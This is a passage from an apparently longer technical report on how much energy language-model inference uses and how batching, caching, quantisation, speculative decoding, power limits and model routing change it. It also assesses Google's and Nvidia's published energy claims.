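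A service that already handles many requests at once gains less from larger batches. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, tested 46 AI models on the H100 and its successor, the B200, and found that larger batches cut energy per token three- to fivefold. For chat with a 32-billion-parameter model on one B200, raising the batch from 128 requests to 512 cut the energy per token only from 0.209 to 0.151 joules. GPU memory limits the batch size because each conversation takes up space in it. When the same model wrote long solutions to problems, no more than 128 requests fitted.

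The way a server groups requests into batches also affects energy use. The simplest method collects a group of requests and finishes them all before starting the next group. The software pads short prompts to the length of the longest one, and the chip uses energy processing the padding. With continuous batching, a new request can replace a finished one after any token.

Delavande and colleagues tested continuous batching with 10,000 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model, on an H100. A program that handled requests one by one used about 430 joules per request, and a server with continuous batching used 35, or 12.5 times less. Part of that gain came from other optimisations in the server software.

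They also report that sending requests exactly half a second apart cut the energy to about 4 joules, a hundredfold saving. But a GPU that idles at 120 watts uses 60 joules in half a second, so the measurement seems to have left out some of the power the chip drew between requests.

Servers can only batch the requests that arrive. When traffic is light, an operator can save energy by moving the work onto fewer GPUs and switching the others off. One system that Masthan Ali and colleagues reviewed adjusts capacity in this way, which cut its energy use by an average of 24.7 per cent compared with a standard Nvidia server. Users may wait longer if a GPU first has to load the model.

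### Caching work the model has already done

The attention step compares each new token with every earlier one, using numbers called keys and values that the model has computed for each earlier token. A key-value (KV) cache keeps these numbers in memory. Without it, the model would have to process the entire text again for every new token. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 100-token answer, it would process about 105,000 tokens instead of about 1,100. Practically all serving software already uses a KV cache, so it offers no further saving, but the cache takes up memory that could hold a larger batch.

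Prompt caching, also called prefix caching, goes further by keeping the keys and values for later requests that start with the same text. For example, the prompt for each turn of a conversation contains all the previous turns. In a three-turn example in *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026), the model processes 20 prompt tokens without prompt caching and 8 with it. Coding agents reuse far more of their input, and *SARP* (2026) reports that the cache supplied 95.7 per cent of the input tokens in recorded sessions of Claude Code and Codex.

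The energy saving is smaller than these percentages suggest. In *PrefixBench-H100*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) sent 40 requests, one at a time, to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on an H100. All the requests began with the same 8,192 tokens. Caching cut the energy per request from 443 to 337 joules, or 24 per cent, with the serving program vLLM, and from 496 to 399 joules, or 20 per cent, with Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. The cache held about 92 per cent of the input, but the model still had to write each answer, which takes a lot of energy when requests run one at a time. The wait for the first token fell more sharply, from 345 to 53 milliseconds with vLLM.

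Prompt caching becomes much less effective when the cached texts no longer fit in memory. Shewale and colleagues repeated the test with a 32-billion-parameter model, which left room for only about 79,000 tokens of cache. When requests used 64 different opening texts, vLLM's cache supplied 12.6 per cent of the input. A cache that never discarded anything would have supplied 66.7 per cent.

Programmers can help by keeping the opening of each prompt identical. Fixed instructions should come first, and anything that changes, such as the date or the user's name, should come last, because the cache can't reuse anything after the first difference.

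### Fewer bits per number

Quantisation, the use of fewer bits per number, can save energy on data movement and arithmetic, but the measured savings depend on how busy the chip is.

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) compared 16-bit and 8-bit versions of the same models in 28 matched pairs, on hardware ranging from one consumer GPU to a server with eight H100s. The 8-bit versions used 27 per cent less energy on average, and their scores on seven benchmarks fell by a median of only 0.15 points. The saving ranged from 16 per cent on the consumer GPU to 31 per cent on a workstation GPU.

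Yang and Armour ran their machines at full load. With small batches, lower-precision formats can increase energy use, because converting between formats takes extra steps and a nearly idle chip gains little from faster arithmetic. Chung and colleagues found that with batches of 8 to 16 requests, the 8-bit versions used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30 per cent. With 65 to 256 requests, they used less in 11 of 12 comparisons, by a median of 11 per cent.

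Compressing a model can raise its energy use if the software is badly suited to the chip. Delavande and colleagues used a popular library to convert models to 8 bits and found that energy per token during decode on an H100 was often two to three times higher than with 32-bit numbers. The library unpacked the compressed numbers in many small steps during the calculation, and the GPU drew its idle power between them. In prefill, where arithmetic dominates, moving from 32-bit to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers cut the energy of the larger models by up to a factor of four.

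### Distilling a large model into a smaller one

A distilled model uses less energy in inference than the large model whose answers it learned from, because it has fewer parameters to read and multiply. Ma and colleagues measured the effect of size in Qwen3 models. With one request at a time, the 14-billion-parameter model used 5.64 joules per token and the 4-billion-parameter model used 1.77, which is 69 per cent less. With 64 requests, they used 0.136 and 0.052 joules per token, a difference of 62 per cent.

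These figures measure only the energy saved by using a smaller model. How much quality a distilled model keeps depends on the task. A mixture-of-experts design also reduces the number of parameters used per token. In tests by Chung and colleagues, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model used 3.56 times less energy per token than a dense model of nearly the same size.

### Separate machines for prefill and decode

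Prefill runs faster at a higher clock speed, whereas decode often gains little. A GPU that does both has to use one clock speed for both. Some operators therefore send each prompt to one group of GPUs for prefill, then copy the resulting KV cache over a fast connection to a second group, which generates the answer. The model does the same calculations, so splitting them should not affect the quality of the answers.

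In a test that replayed recorded conversations, DistServe, a research system that works this way, used up to 43 per cent less energy per token than SGLang, a standard serving program, according to *Energy-Efficient LLM Serving via Disaggregated Attention–FFN and Flexible Frequency Scaling* (2026). DistServe also produced the first token much sooner. The paper's own system also separates the attention and feed-forward parts of each transformer layer and adjusts the clock speed for each. It used up to 49 per cent less energy per token than DistServe while meeting the researchers' limits on waiting times.

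Savings from splitting the phases may overlap with savings from lower power settings. In *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), combining a power limit with a fixed clock speed gave a 70-billion-parameter model 44 per cent more tokens per joule when both phases shared machines, but only 4 per cent more when the phases were split.

Sharing also lengthens waiting times. On one shared system, a setting that suited decode made the wait for the first token 11 times as long for the slowest 1 per cent of requests. A gentler setting avoided this but lost about a third of the gain.

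### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small model or another method that takes little compute drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one token of its own. The text should be as good as what the large model would produce alone, but generating it requires reading the large model's parameters fewer times.

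Let k be the number of drafted tokens and a the chance that the large model accepts a token when it has accepted all the ones before it. The first drafted token counts with probability a, the second with probability a², and so on. Together with the large model's own token, that gives 1 + a + a² + … + a^k, which simplifies to:

**Expected tokens per large-model pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)**

With an acceptance rate of 0.8 and four drafted tokens, each pass yields about 3.4 tokens. Doubling the draft to eight tokens raises this only to 4.3, because a long draft is likely to contain a mistake early on. With an acceptance rate of 0.5 and four drafted tokens, each pass yields just 1.9 tokens.

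Rejected tokens waste both the energy used to draft them and the energy the large model uses to check them. In the first example, the large model processes five tokens per pass and keeps an average of 3.4, so about a third of its arithmetic is wasted. This matters little when the server has one user, because reading the parameters uses most of the energy. In a large batch, the arithmetic units are already busy with other users' requests, so rejected tokens take time away from useful work.

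Ma and colleagues measured five drafting methods for speculative decoding with 11 models on H100 and H200 GPUs. For one request at a time, the best method for each model saved a median of 54 per cent of the energy. For 64 requests at once, the best method saved 15 to 52 per cent, depending on the model. For Qwen3-8B, the saving fell from 60 per cent with one request to 22 per cent with 64. Speculative decoding also cut that model's time per token for a single user from 9.4 to 3.8 milliseconds.

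A server using speculative decoding for one user needed about as much energy per token as an ordinary server handling two to eight users at once. Batching is therefore the easier way to save energy when users can wait a little longer, while speculative decoding suits services that need fast answers.

The results above are for computer code, which is repetitive and easy to predict. With one drafting method, a large coding model answering 64 requests accepted 5.9 tokens per pass on code and used 51 per cent less energy. On ordinary conversation it accepted only 2 to 3 tokens per pass and used more energy than plain decoding. Drafting by copying from the recent text takes less computation, but it used more energy on every mixture-of-experts model, even with a single user.

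Speeding up a model does not always reduce its energy use. In *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies* (2026), two speculative decoding methods made Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, faster but raised its energy use. Test conditions can exaggerate the benefit. *Towards Green Text Generation* (2026) reports 2.51 times less energy per token for legal text on an Apple computer, but that test ran without a KV cache, so the plain decoding used for comparison took 10 to 13 joules per token. Ma and colleagues found that switching off a common optimisation in GPU software made speculative decoding on mixture-of-experts models look 19 to 39 percentage points better than it would in production.

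### Power limits and clock speeds

An operator can cap a GPU's power draw and let the chip adjust its clock speed, or fix the clock speed directly. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) points out that a power cap has no effect while the chip draws less than the cap, as often happens during decode.

*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested power limits from 300 to 600 watts per GPU on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. For a single request that needed long reasoning, the chips generated about 48 tokens a second at every limit from 400 watts up. Each chip drew about 420 watts when the limit allowed it, so the 400-watt limit saved some power without slowing them. At 300 watts, the speed fell by a factor of 3.1 while the rest of the server kept drawing power, so the whole machine used 2.5 times as much energy per token as at 400 watts. When the server handled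 four requests a second, the 300-watt limit was the best setting but saved only 4 per cent compared with 400 watts.

Fixing the clock speed gave slightly larger savings in tests by Ma and colleagues. On an H200 running Qwen3-8B, lowering the clock to 1,500 megahertz cut energy use by 4 to 11 per cent and speed by 3 to 7 per cent. With speculative decoding and batches of 16 or more, the same setting saved no energy, because the busy chip had already slowed to about that clock speed to stay within its normal power limit.

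Power limits can save more when a chip normally runs close to its maximum. Masthan Ali and colleagues describe a test in which a power limit cut the energy use of a 65-billion-parameter Llama model by 22 to 24 per cent and slowed it by 5 to 8 per cent. The best setting may change with the model, chip or traffic, so an operator has to measure each combination.

### Choosing the model and routing requests

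A programmer who calls a model over the internet cannot change its batch size or clock speed but can choose which model to call. Yang and Armour tested 86 open models. Only 21 of the 82 set-ups in their main comparison offered the best available score for their energy use. The others typically used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as an alternative that scored at least as well.

The largest gap in energy use was 27-fold. Granite-4.2-30b with reasoning on scored 77.6 and used 1,307 watt-hours, while a Gemma 4 model with reasoning off scored 79.5 and used 49.

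Token counts do not reliably identify the efficient models. Ranking models by token count put 18 to 24 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, and two Gemma models that generated almost the same number of tokens differed 23-fold in energy use. The ranking by energy barely changed from one type of GPU to another, so measurements from one machine can help people choose models for others.

A program called a router can save energy by sending easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) estimated the savings from routing requests between four small models on an Apple laptop chip and a 235-billion-parameter model on an H200. A perfect router would save 80.4 per cent of the energy used when every request goes to the large model. A router that chose correctly 60 per cent of the time would still save 48.4 per cent, with the large model handling the misdirected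 requests.

These estimates are for a favourable design, in which the router chooses a model before any model answers. Other systems have the small model answer first and call the large one only if the small one seems unsure. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) counts the energy of both models for requests that go to the large one. Suppose the small model uses a tenth of the large one's energy. If it passes half of the requests to the large model, the system uses 60 per cent of the energy the large model would use alone. If it passes along more than nine in ten, the system uses more energy than the large model alone.

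Even when a small model eventually gets a hard request right, it can write so many tokens that it uses more time and energy than a large one, as happens for some tasks in the simulation in *Energy-Aware Routing to Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *Measured Joules, Learned Routes* (2026) trains a router on measured GPU energy because a model's price and parameter count do not fully predict how much energy a particular request will use.

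### Shorter prompts, shorter answers and no answer at all

Masthan Ali and colleagues collected results for several changes that an application's programmers can make:

| Change | Reported saving | Drawback or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Use prompts designed to need less energy | 20–45% of energy | None in accuracy |
| Retrieve fewer background documents | 21–51% of energy | Accuracy falls at the strictest setting |
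| Stop writing code once it passes its tests | Up to 89% of energy | Someone has to supply the tests |
| Reuse stored answers to similar questions | About 35% of carbon emissions | A similar question may need a different answer |

The last of these avoids running the model when a suitable answer is already stored. Ordinary code can also replace a language model for many other tasks, such as adding up an invoice, looking up an opening time or checking that a form is complete.

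Limiting the length of answers can backfire if the limit is too tight. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B 1,319 school maths problems with different limits:

| Maximum tokens per answer | Answers cut off | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

If the server cuts off an answer at a length limit before it reaches the result, it wastes the energy used to generate that answer, and the user may well ask again. A limit works best as protection against the occasional answer that runs far too long. To shorten typical answers, a programmer has to change the prompt or the model's settings.

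Turning off a model's reasoning mode saves the most energy of any such change. In 44 comparisons by Yang and Armour, the same model used about 3.7 times as much energy with reasoning on, and its average benchmark score rose by a median of 4.5 points. Eight of the 44 models scored lower with reasoning on. Some of these ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, so a higher limit might have raised their scores.

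The value of a higher token limit depends on the model. Yang and Armour raised the limit for four models from 32,000 tokens to as many as 128,000. Scores on a mathematics competition rose by 7 to 25 points, while energy use rose by a factor of 1.1 to 6.1. For the final doubling of the limit, one model used about 1 watt-hour for each extra point and another used 239. In long answers, the last tokens each used 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first ones, partly because long texts fill the memory and leave room for fewer users.

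### Combining methods: *Tu(r)ning AI Green*

An application can use several of these methods together, but their savings do not always combine. In *Tu(r)ning AI Green*, Rajput, Saad and Sharma (2025) tested 22 changes separately and then in several combinations. The best combination cut energy use by 94.6 per cent and kept about 96 per cent of the original F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both false alarms and missed cases.

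The test was small, with one data set and one workstation GPU, an Nvidia RTX 5000 Ada. The researchers took ModernBERT, a language model that classifies text instead of writing it, and trained it further to recognise vulnerable program code. The original version used 0.512 kilowatt-hours, about as much as an electric kettle uses in 10 to 15 minutes. Training used roughly 90 per cent of that, so the result is weak evidence about the energy a large language model uses for inference.

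The accuracy loss is also larger than it sounds. The best combination lowered the F1 score from 0.994 to about 0.954 out of 1, so the shortfall from a perfect score grew almost eightfold. Removing 20 of the model's 22 layers saved 84.6 per cent of the energy by itself and lowered the score by less than 0.1 per cent, which suggests that a far smaller model could have handled the task from the start.

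Some savings combined almost multiplicatively. Compiling the program for the GPU saved 38 per cent and 16-bit training saved 21 per cent. Multiplying the fractions of energy still used after each change predicts a saving of 51 per cent for both together, and the measured saving was 46 per cent. With 12 layers also removed, the predicted saving was 75 per cent and the measured saving was 74 per cent.

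Other changes saved less energy when combined, or increased energy use. A more efficient attention method saved 27 per cent on its own, but a bundle of four changes that included it saved only 13 per cent. A technique that reduces memory use by repeating some calculations raised energy use by 31 per cent. Limiting the GPU to 100 watts raised it by 26.5 per cent because training took 2.6 times as long.

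Rajput and colleagues conclude that developers should plan for energy use from the start and choose methods that save different resources. The serving experiments support choosing methods together, since batching reduces the energy speculative decoding can save, and using 8-bit numbers may save none until the batch is large enough.

### Falling prices as a measure of efficiency

Companies that run the leading closed models rarely publish energy figures, so some researchers use prices to track efficiency. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of models from April 2024 to late 2025 and calculated the cost of completing a benchmark with each one. They counted all the tokens each model used, including reasoning tokens, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it writes long answers.

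For models that offered the best score for their price, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To estimate the contribution of better algorithms, the team looked only at open models, which leave less room for profit because any company can run them, and divided the fall in their prices by the fall in hardware prices. That left a fall of about 3-fold a year.

On a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The average price of running the benchmarks did not fall, because newer models were larger and generated more text.

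Price is an imperfect guide to energy use because electricity is a small part of the cost of running a model. Yang and Armour estimate that the GPUs needed to match the speed of one workstation chip cost $24,000 to $34,000 to buy and $500 to $1,700 a year to power. A method that halved the electricity without making the chips faster would barely affect the price, and a cheaper chip could lower the price while raising energy use.

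Profits and competition also affect prices. Among models with middling scores on the science test, the team saw a sudden price drop for closed models but not for open ones, and suspected a price war rather than a technical advance. Companies may also sell open models below cost to win customers. The team used the cheapest provider at each date, which may answer slowly, run larger batches or use different chips from its rivals.

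Direct measurements suggest that energy efficiency has improved more slowly than the 3-fold a year estimated from prices. *The Price of Progress* cites a finding from *Intelligence per Watt* that, on the same hardware, better models improved energy efficiency 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025, or about 1.8-fold a year.

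## Do savings in compute show up as savings in measured energy?

Savings in compute usually reduce measured energy, but energy often falls by less than compute, and some large energy savings involve no change in the number of operations. The most detailed evidence from a service in daily use comes from Google. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median text request to the Gemini assistant used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. The 2025 figure looks plausible, but the 33-fold fall depends heavily on how the median was defined and on the starting month.

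### Why energy can fall by less than compute

An algorithm that does less arithmetic may not reduce the energy a chip uses to move data or to stay switched on. Suppose a job uses 1,000 joules: 300 for arithmetic, 400 for fetching data and 300 for the constant power the chip draws while it runs. A new method halves the arithmetic but reads the same data, and it takes just as long because the chip was already waiting for memory. It saves 150 joules, or 15 per cent.

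For the same reason, a method that does more arithmetic can sometimes be the better choice. Kowalski and colleagues describe an example in CODA, an airflow simulator that French and German aerospace researchers are developing with Airbus. Processors have become much faster relative to memory, which favours "high-order" methods over low-order ones because they have higher arithmetic intensity, meaning they do more operations per byte fetched.

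Other methods save operations by making the work uneven. An airflow simulation divides space into cells and calculates the flow in each. With adaptive mesh refinement, it uses small cells only where it needs the detail, so it calculates far fewer cells. But it also has to keep track of cells of different sizes and repeatedly redistribute the work so that no processors run out and wait. Kowalski and colleagues warn that this overhead can outweigh the saving if programmers implement the method badly.

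Large AI training runs also waste energy because developers never divide the work perfectly evenly among the GPUs. Some finish early and draw power while they wait for the rest. Nvidia's *Maximize AI Factory Energy Efficiency Through Full-Stack Inference and Training Optimizations* describes a remedy from researchers at the University of Michigan, who slow down the GPUs that have less to do. This saves energy without lengthening the run or changing the number of operations.

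Chips often run well below their potential even when they have work. According to the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, well-optimised models reach only 35 to 45 per cent of the compute performance the chips can deliver. The figure is probably lower for inference, because the amount of work changes with the number and complexity of users' requests. Slow networks, failed hardware and gaps between training projects also reduce performance.

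Moving a program to a GPU or using vector instructions can shorten its run time but raise power draw enough to cancel the energy saving.

### The same operations with a twelfth of the energy

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Jon Saad-Falcon, Avanika Narayan and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, measured the energy used by the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on Nvidia's B200 chip. Each request used 6,449 joules when the chip processed one at a time and 548 joules, about a twelfth as much, when it processed 64 at once. An estimate based on operation counts would give roughly the same energy per request in both cases, because the model and chip were the same.

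The power readings explain the difference. The chip drew 255 watts with one request and 883 watts with 64. Dividing energy by power gives about 25 seconds for the single request and about 40 seconds for the batch. The chip therefore did 64 times as much useful work in 1.6 times the time, at 3.5 times the power.

Batch size also affected which model looked more efficient. With one request at a time, Qwen3-8B gave 8.9 successful answers per 100,000 joules and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, gave 6.7. With 64 requests at once, GPT-OSS-120B gave 132 and Qwen3-8B gave 105. These two models swapped places even though the researchers say that rankings stay stable as the batch size changes.

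The same team's simulation of routing between small models on an Apple M4 Max chip and a large model in a data centre also allows a comparison of compute with energy. These are the savings for ordinary chat, depending on how large the small models were allowed to be:

| Largest small model (active parameters or fewer) | Cut in compute | Cut in energy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 65.1% (2.9-fold) | 63.5% (2.7-fold) |
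| 8 billion | 83.1% (5.9-fold) | 79.6% (4.9-fold) |
| 14 billion | 93.0% (14-fold) | 87.0% (7.7-fold) |
| 20 billion | 97.4% (38-fold) | 89.4% (9.4-fold) |

The smallest cut in compute reduced energy almost in proportion, but a 38-fold cut in compute reduced energy only about ninefold. The gap is less obvious in percentages, with compute down 97.4% and energy down 89.4%, but the share of energy remaining is about four times the share of compute remaining. The hardware is probably part of the reason. When both ran identical models one request at a time, the B200 gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many successful answers per joule as the M4 Max.

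Energy savings are sometimes larger than compute savings. With a perfect router and a mix of chat and harder questions, energy use fell by 80.4 per cent and compute by 77.3 per cent.

Energy can also fall a great deal when the operation count does not change. One study converted eight models from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers and found that measured energy per request fell by a factor of 3 to 3.5. Accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points from 16 bits to 8, and by about as much again from 8 to 4.

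### More intelligence per watt may not mean less energy

The team's main result is a 5.3-fold gain in what they call intelligence per watt, which is the share of requests a model answers successfully divided by the average power the chip draws. A test question counts as a success if the answer is right. A chat reply counts if another language model judges it at least as good as the reply from a 235-billion-parameter model. For each year, the researchers paired a leading model of up to 20 billion active parameters with a leading chip that an individual could own. The last column below follows from the two before it:

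| Year | Model and chip | Successful answers | Successes per watt (thousandths) | Average power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B on Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.79 | 293 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B on RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 1.80 | 271 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 4.18 | 171 |

The researchers attribute a factor of 3.1 in the gain to better models and a factor of 1.7 to better chips. In the table, the first is the rise in successful answers, from 23.2 to 71.3 per cent, and the second is the fall in power, from 293 to 171 watts. The gain from models is therefore a gain in quality, and it does not show that a request to a newer model uses less energy. Crediting the whole fall in power to the chips is also a simplification, because the model changed each year too, and different models load a chip differently.

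Power is also a poor guide to energy when one machine takes much longer than another to do the same task. In a test on computer-terminal tasks, the model MiniMax-M2.5 ran on an M4 Max and on a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The M4 Max drew 295 watts and took 22.3 seconds per task, while the server drew 1,151 watts and took 2.0 seconds. The M4 Max scored 3.7 times higher on intelligence per watt but used 2.9 times as much energy per task.

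When the researchers divided success by joules instead of watts, the gain was 18-fold, with 3.1-fold from models and 5.9-fold from chips. They give the period for that figure as 16 months rather than two years, so the two totals may not be comparable. Chips contribute more of the gain on this measure because newer ones finish sooner as well as drawing less power. Electricity bills depend on joules, though a laptop maker worried about heat may care more about the gain per watt.

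All these measurements cover only the AI chip or, on Apple's machines, the graphics part of the chip. They exclude the rest of the computer, the cooling and any machines waiting in reserve. The power readings come from the manufacturers' software, which can be wrong by 10 to 15 per cent.

### One model, two benchmarks and a sixfold gap

A figure's measurement boundary is the set of energy uses it includes. Epoch AI, for example, estimates power use in leading AI data centres at four levels: the GPUs alone, whole servers, all computing equipment including network switches, and the entire facility. These estimates assume peak operation, whereas a yearly average would also have to account for quieter hours.

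Two public benchmarks, the AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY, measure the energy that AI models use on standard chips. They differ from each other and from Google's method, as Elsworth and colleagues explain:

| | AI Energy Score | ML.ENERGY | Google's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered hardware | H100 GPUs | A100 or H100 GPUs | Google's AI chips and their host computers |
| Requests handled at once | One | Varies, to imitate a real service | Whatever the real service handles |
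| Rest of the computer | Left out, but suggests adding 30% | Estimated | Metered |
| Cooling and power losses | Left out, but suggests a PUE of 1.2 | Not metered | Actual PUE, about 1.1 |
| Idle machines in reserve | Left out | Not metered | Metered |

The AI Energy Score gives models star ratings and tests them one request at a time, which makes comparisons between models simple and repeatable. A busy data centre processes many requests together and uses less energy on each, so the absolute figures are too high for that setting. ML.ENERGY, a project at the University of Michigan, tries to measure what a working service would use, so its figures depend on choices about traffic and batch size.

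Two measurement methods gave results that differed sixfold for the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. One implied about 1.7 watt-hours per request (580 requests per kilowatt-hour), and the other about 0.28 watt-hours (3,600 requests per kilowatt-hour). Elsworth and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions and measurement boundaries, but don't report how much each contributed.

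The difference in measurement boundaries probably cannot explain the sixfold gap by itself. The AI Energy Score's suggested adjustments for the rest of the computer and for cooling would together multiply a GPU-only figure by 1.56. *MIT Technology Review* doubled ML.ENERGY's figures to cover this kind of additional energy use. Batch size changed energy per request 11- to 20-fold on the B200, so a test with one request at a time and a test with realistic traffic could easily differ sixfold. The length of the questions and answers may also have contributed.

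### What Google measured

Google's study covers Gemini Apps, the company's AI assistant. Elsworth and colleagues identified every model that helps answer a request, including smaller ones that classify requests or rank possible answers. They matched each model to the machines running it and measured the power those machines drew through their power supplies. They also recorded how long each machine was assigned to the model and how much of that time it spent idle. They multiplied the energy by the site's PUE to include cooling and power losses, then divided the total for a day or longer by the number of requests in that period.

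For May 2025, the median text request used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules:

| Use of energy | Watt-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips while working | 0.14 | 58% |
| Processors and memory of the host computers | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

Google keeps the idle machines ready for traffic spikes and for failures elsewhere, so Elsworth and colleagues count them as part of the energy the service needs. Their total excludes training, data storage, the internet connection and the user's device. It also excludes the network inside the data centre, whose share they consider negligible for text.

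For comparison, they calculated a second figure that imitates the usual benchmarks by counting only the working AI chips in the tenth of data centres that used the least energy per request. This gives 0.10 watt-hours, less than half of the full figure of 0.24. Counting only the working chips lowers the figure from 0.24 to 0.14, and counting only the most efficient sites lowers it to 0.10. Google's total energy use per request is therefore about 1.7 times that of its working chips alone.

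The figure of 0.24 watt-hours is close to other recent ones. Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical ChatGPT request in early 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave 0.34 that June but did not say what it included. Older figures are higher. A 2023 estimate put a request to GPT-3.5 at about 3 watt-hours, and measurements of the open model BLOOM, processing one request at a time, gave about 4.

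### How far to trust the 33-fold fall

Elsworth and colleagues attribute the fall in energy per request between May 2024 and May 2025 to software. Improvements to the models cut it 23-fold, and keeping machines busier cut it a further 1.4-fold. Together these make a reduction of about 32-fold, which leaves almost nothing to attribute to better chips, although the team also lists chip design among the reasons for its efficiency. Google's reported 44-fold fall in emissions also reflects the company's purchases of clean electricity.

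The 23-fold gain comes from using different models as well as from running the same model with less energy. It includes mixture-of-experts designs, lower precision, speculative decoding and smaller models distilled from larger ones. Sending a request to a small model instead of a large one also counts as a model improvement. This is a legitimate way to save energy, but it differs from algorithmic gains in training, which researchers measure with the result held fixed. Elsworth and colleagues did not hold the questions or the quality of the answers fixed, and both may have changed over the year as new users and new models arrived.

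If 0.24 watt-hours is 33 times less than the earlier figure, the median request in May 2024 used about 8 watt-hours, which is surprisingly high and more than twice the 2023 estimate for GPT-3.5. This may have been because a large model was then serving too little traffic to fill its machines. A service that starts out that inefficient can improve quickly once, but is unlikely to keep improving at the same rate. The fall might also have been much smaller if measured from a different month.

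Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per request for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and counted requests along the ranking until they reached half of the total. The median they report is the average for the model they reached at that point, not the median energy of individual requests.

This method can turn a small shift in traffic into a large change in the reported median. For example, a service might have a small model that uses 0.25 watt-hours per request and a large one that uses 8. If the small model handles 45 per cent of requests, the reported median is 8 watt-hours. If its share rises to 55 per cent, the median falls 32-fold to 0.25, but the average energy per request falls by only 17 per cent, from 4.5 to 3.7 watt-hours.

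The study doesn't show that this happened at Google, but the published figures don't rule it out, because they include neither the mean nor the split of requests between models. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few requests use a great deal of energy, either because they involve many tokens or because they go to models with little traffic. The median reasonably describes the energy use a typical user causes. But the service's total electricity use equals the mean energy per request multiplied by the number of requests, and both can rise while the median falls.

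All of the study's authors work for Google, which benefits from a low figure, and outsiders cannot inspect the internal systems they measured. However, the study describes its method in enough detail for readers to find these weaknesses, and it uses a wider boundary than the benchmarks, which raises Google's figure. Similar estimates from elsewhere also make the 0.24 watt-hours believable. The 33-fold fall has no such outside support, and it is far larger than the roughly threefold yearly gain from algorithms that researchers infer from the prices of open models.

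### Nvidia's claim that only 60 per cent of the power does AI work

Google's breakdown assigns 83 per cent of the energy to working machines, including their host computers. Nvidia gives a much lower figure for data centres, according to *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, 2026), an October 2026 article on the technology site TechRadar. Its headline also attributes 10 per cent of the power to failures and restarts.

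The number comes from an Nvidia post, *Maximizing AI Factory Performance per Watt with NVIDIA DSX MaxLPS*, in which Nvidia divides up a 100-megawatt supply:

| Part of the supply | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Cooling and other facility overhead | 20 |
| Losses in the racks that hold the computers | 10 |
| Failures, restarts and saving progress during long jobs | 10 |
| Left for AI work | 60 |

Nvidia calls this budget "representative", and it was not measured at a particular site. The company's descriptions of the shortfall also differ. *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* attributes it to cooling and rack-level inefficiency and does not mention failures. *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* gives it as up to 40 per cent of power lost before reaching the computing equipment, at sites of about a gigawatt.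 Both "up to" and "as little as" describe a bad case rather than an average.

The budget's largest deduction, for overhead, varies a lot between data centres. Twenty megawatts of overhead in every 100 corresponds to a PUE of 1.25, which Nvidia gives for its Blackwell systems. Nvidia gives 1.1 for its newer Vera Rubin systems, which would cut the overhead to about 9 megawatts. Google's average is 1.09. The deduction for failures, restarts and saved progress applies more to training than to chat, because a long training job has to save its progress regularly and resume from the last saved point when a machine fails.

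All three posts promote Nvidia's DSX products, which the company markets as a way to close the gap. One of them, MaxLPS, monitors how much power each rack uses and lends the unused allowance to other racks. Nvidia says this lets operators install up to 40 per cent more GPUs on the same supply. But its technical guide, *Inference power pilot*, tells engineers to treat a figure of roughly 40 per cent "only as an experiment starting point" and to check their own hardware and workload first.

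The claim also confuses two quantities that the word "power" can mean. A site's power budget is the most it may draw, whereas its energy use is what it draws over time. Operators traditionally reserve enough power for every rack to run at its maximum, but inference rarely does so for long. In Nvidia's example, a site with a 540-kilowatt budget leaves 170 kilowatts unused. Nobody generates that power for the site, so no electricity is wasted. If the operator adds another rack to use the spare capacity, the site does more AI work with the same grid connection but also uses more electricity.

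## Why does total energy use rise while each task uses less?

Total energy use is the number of tasks multiplied by the energy each one takes. For AI, the number and size of the tasks have grown faster than the energy for any given task has fallen. More people use AI, they use it for more demanding work, and developers use much of the efficiency gain in training to build larger models. Cheaper computing probably caused some of this growth, but nobody knows how much. Of the few estimates of how strongly demand responds to price, some are high enough for efficiency gains to raise total energy use and others are not.

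### How fast data centres' electricity use is growing

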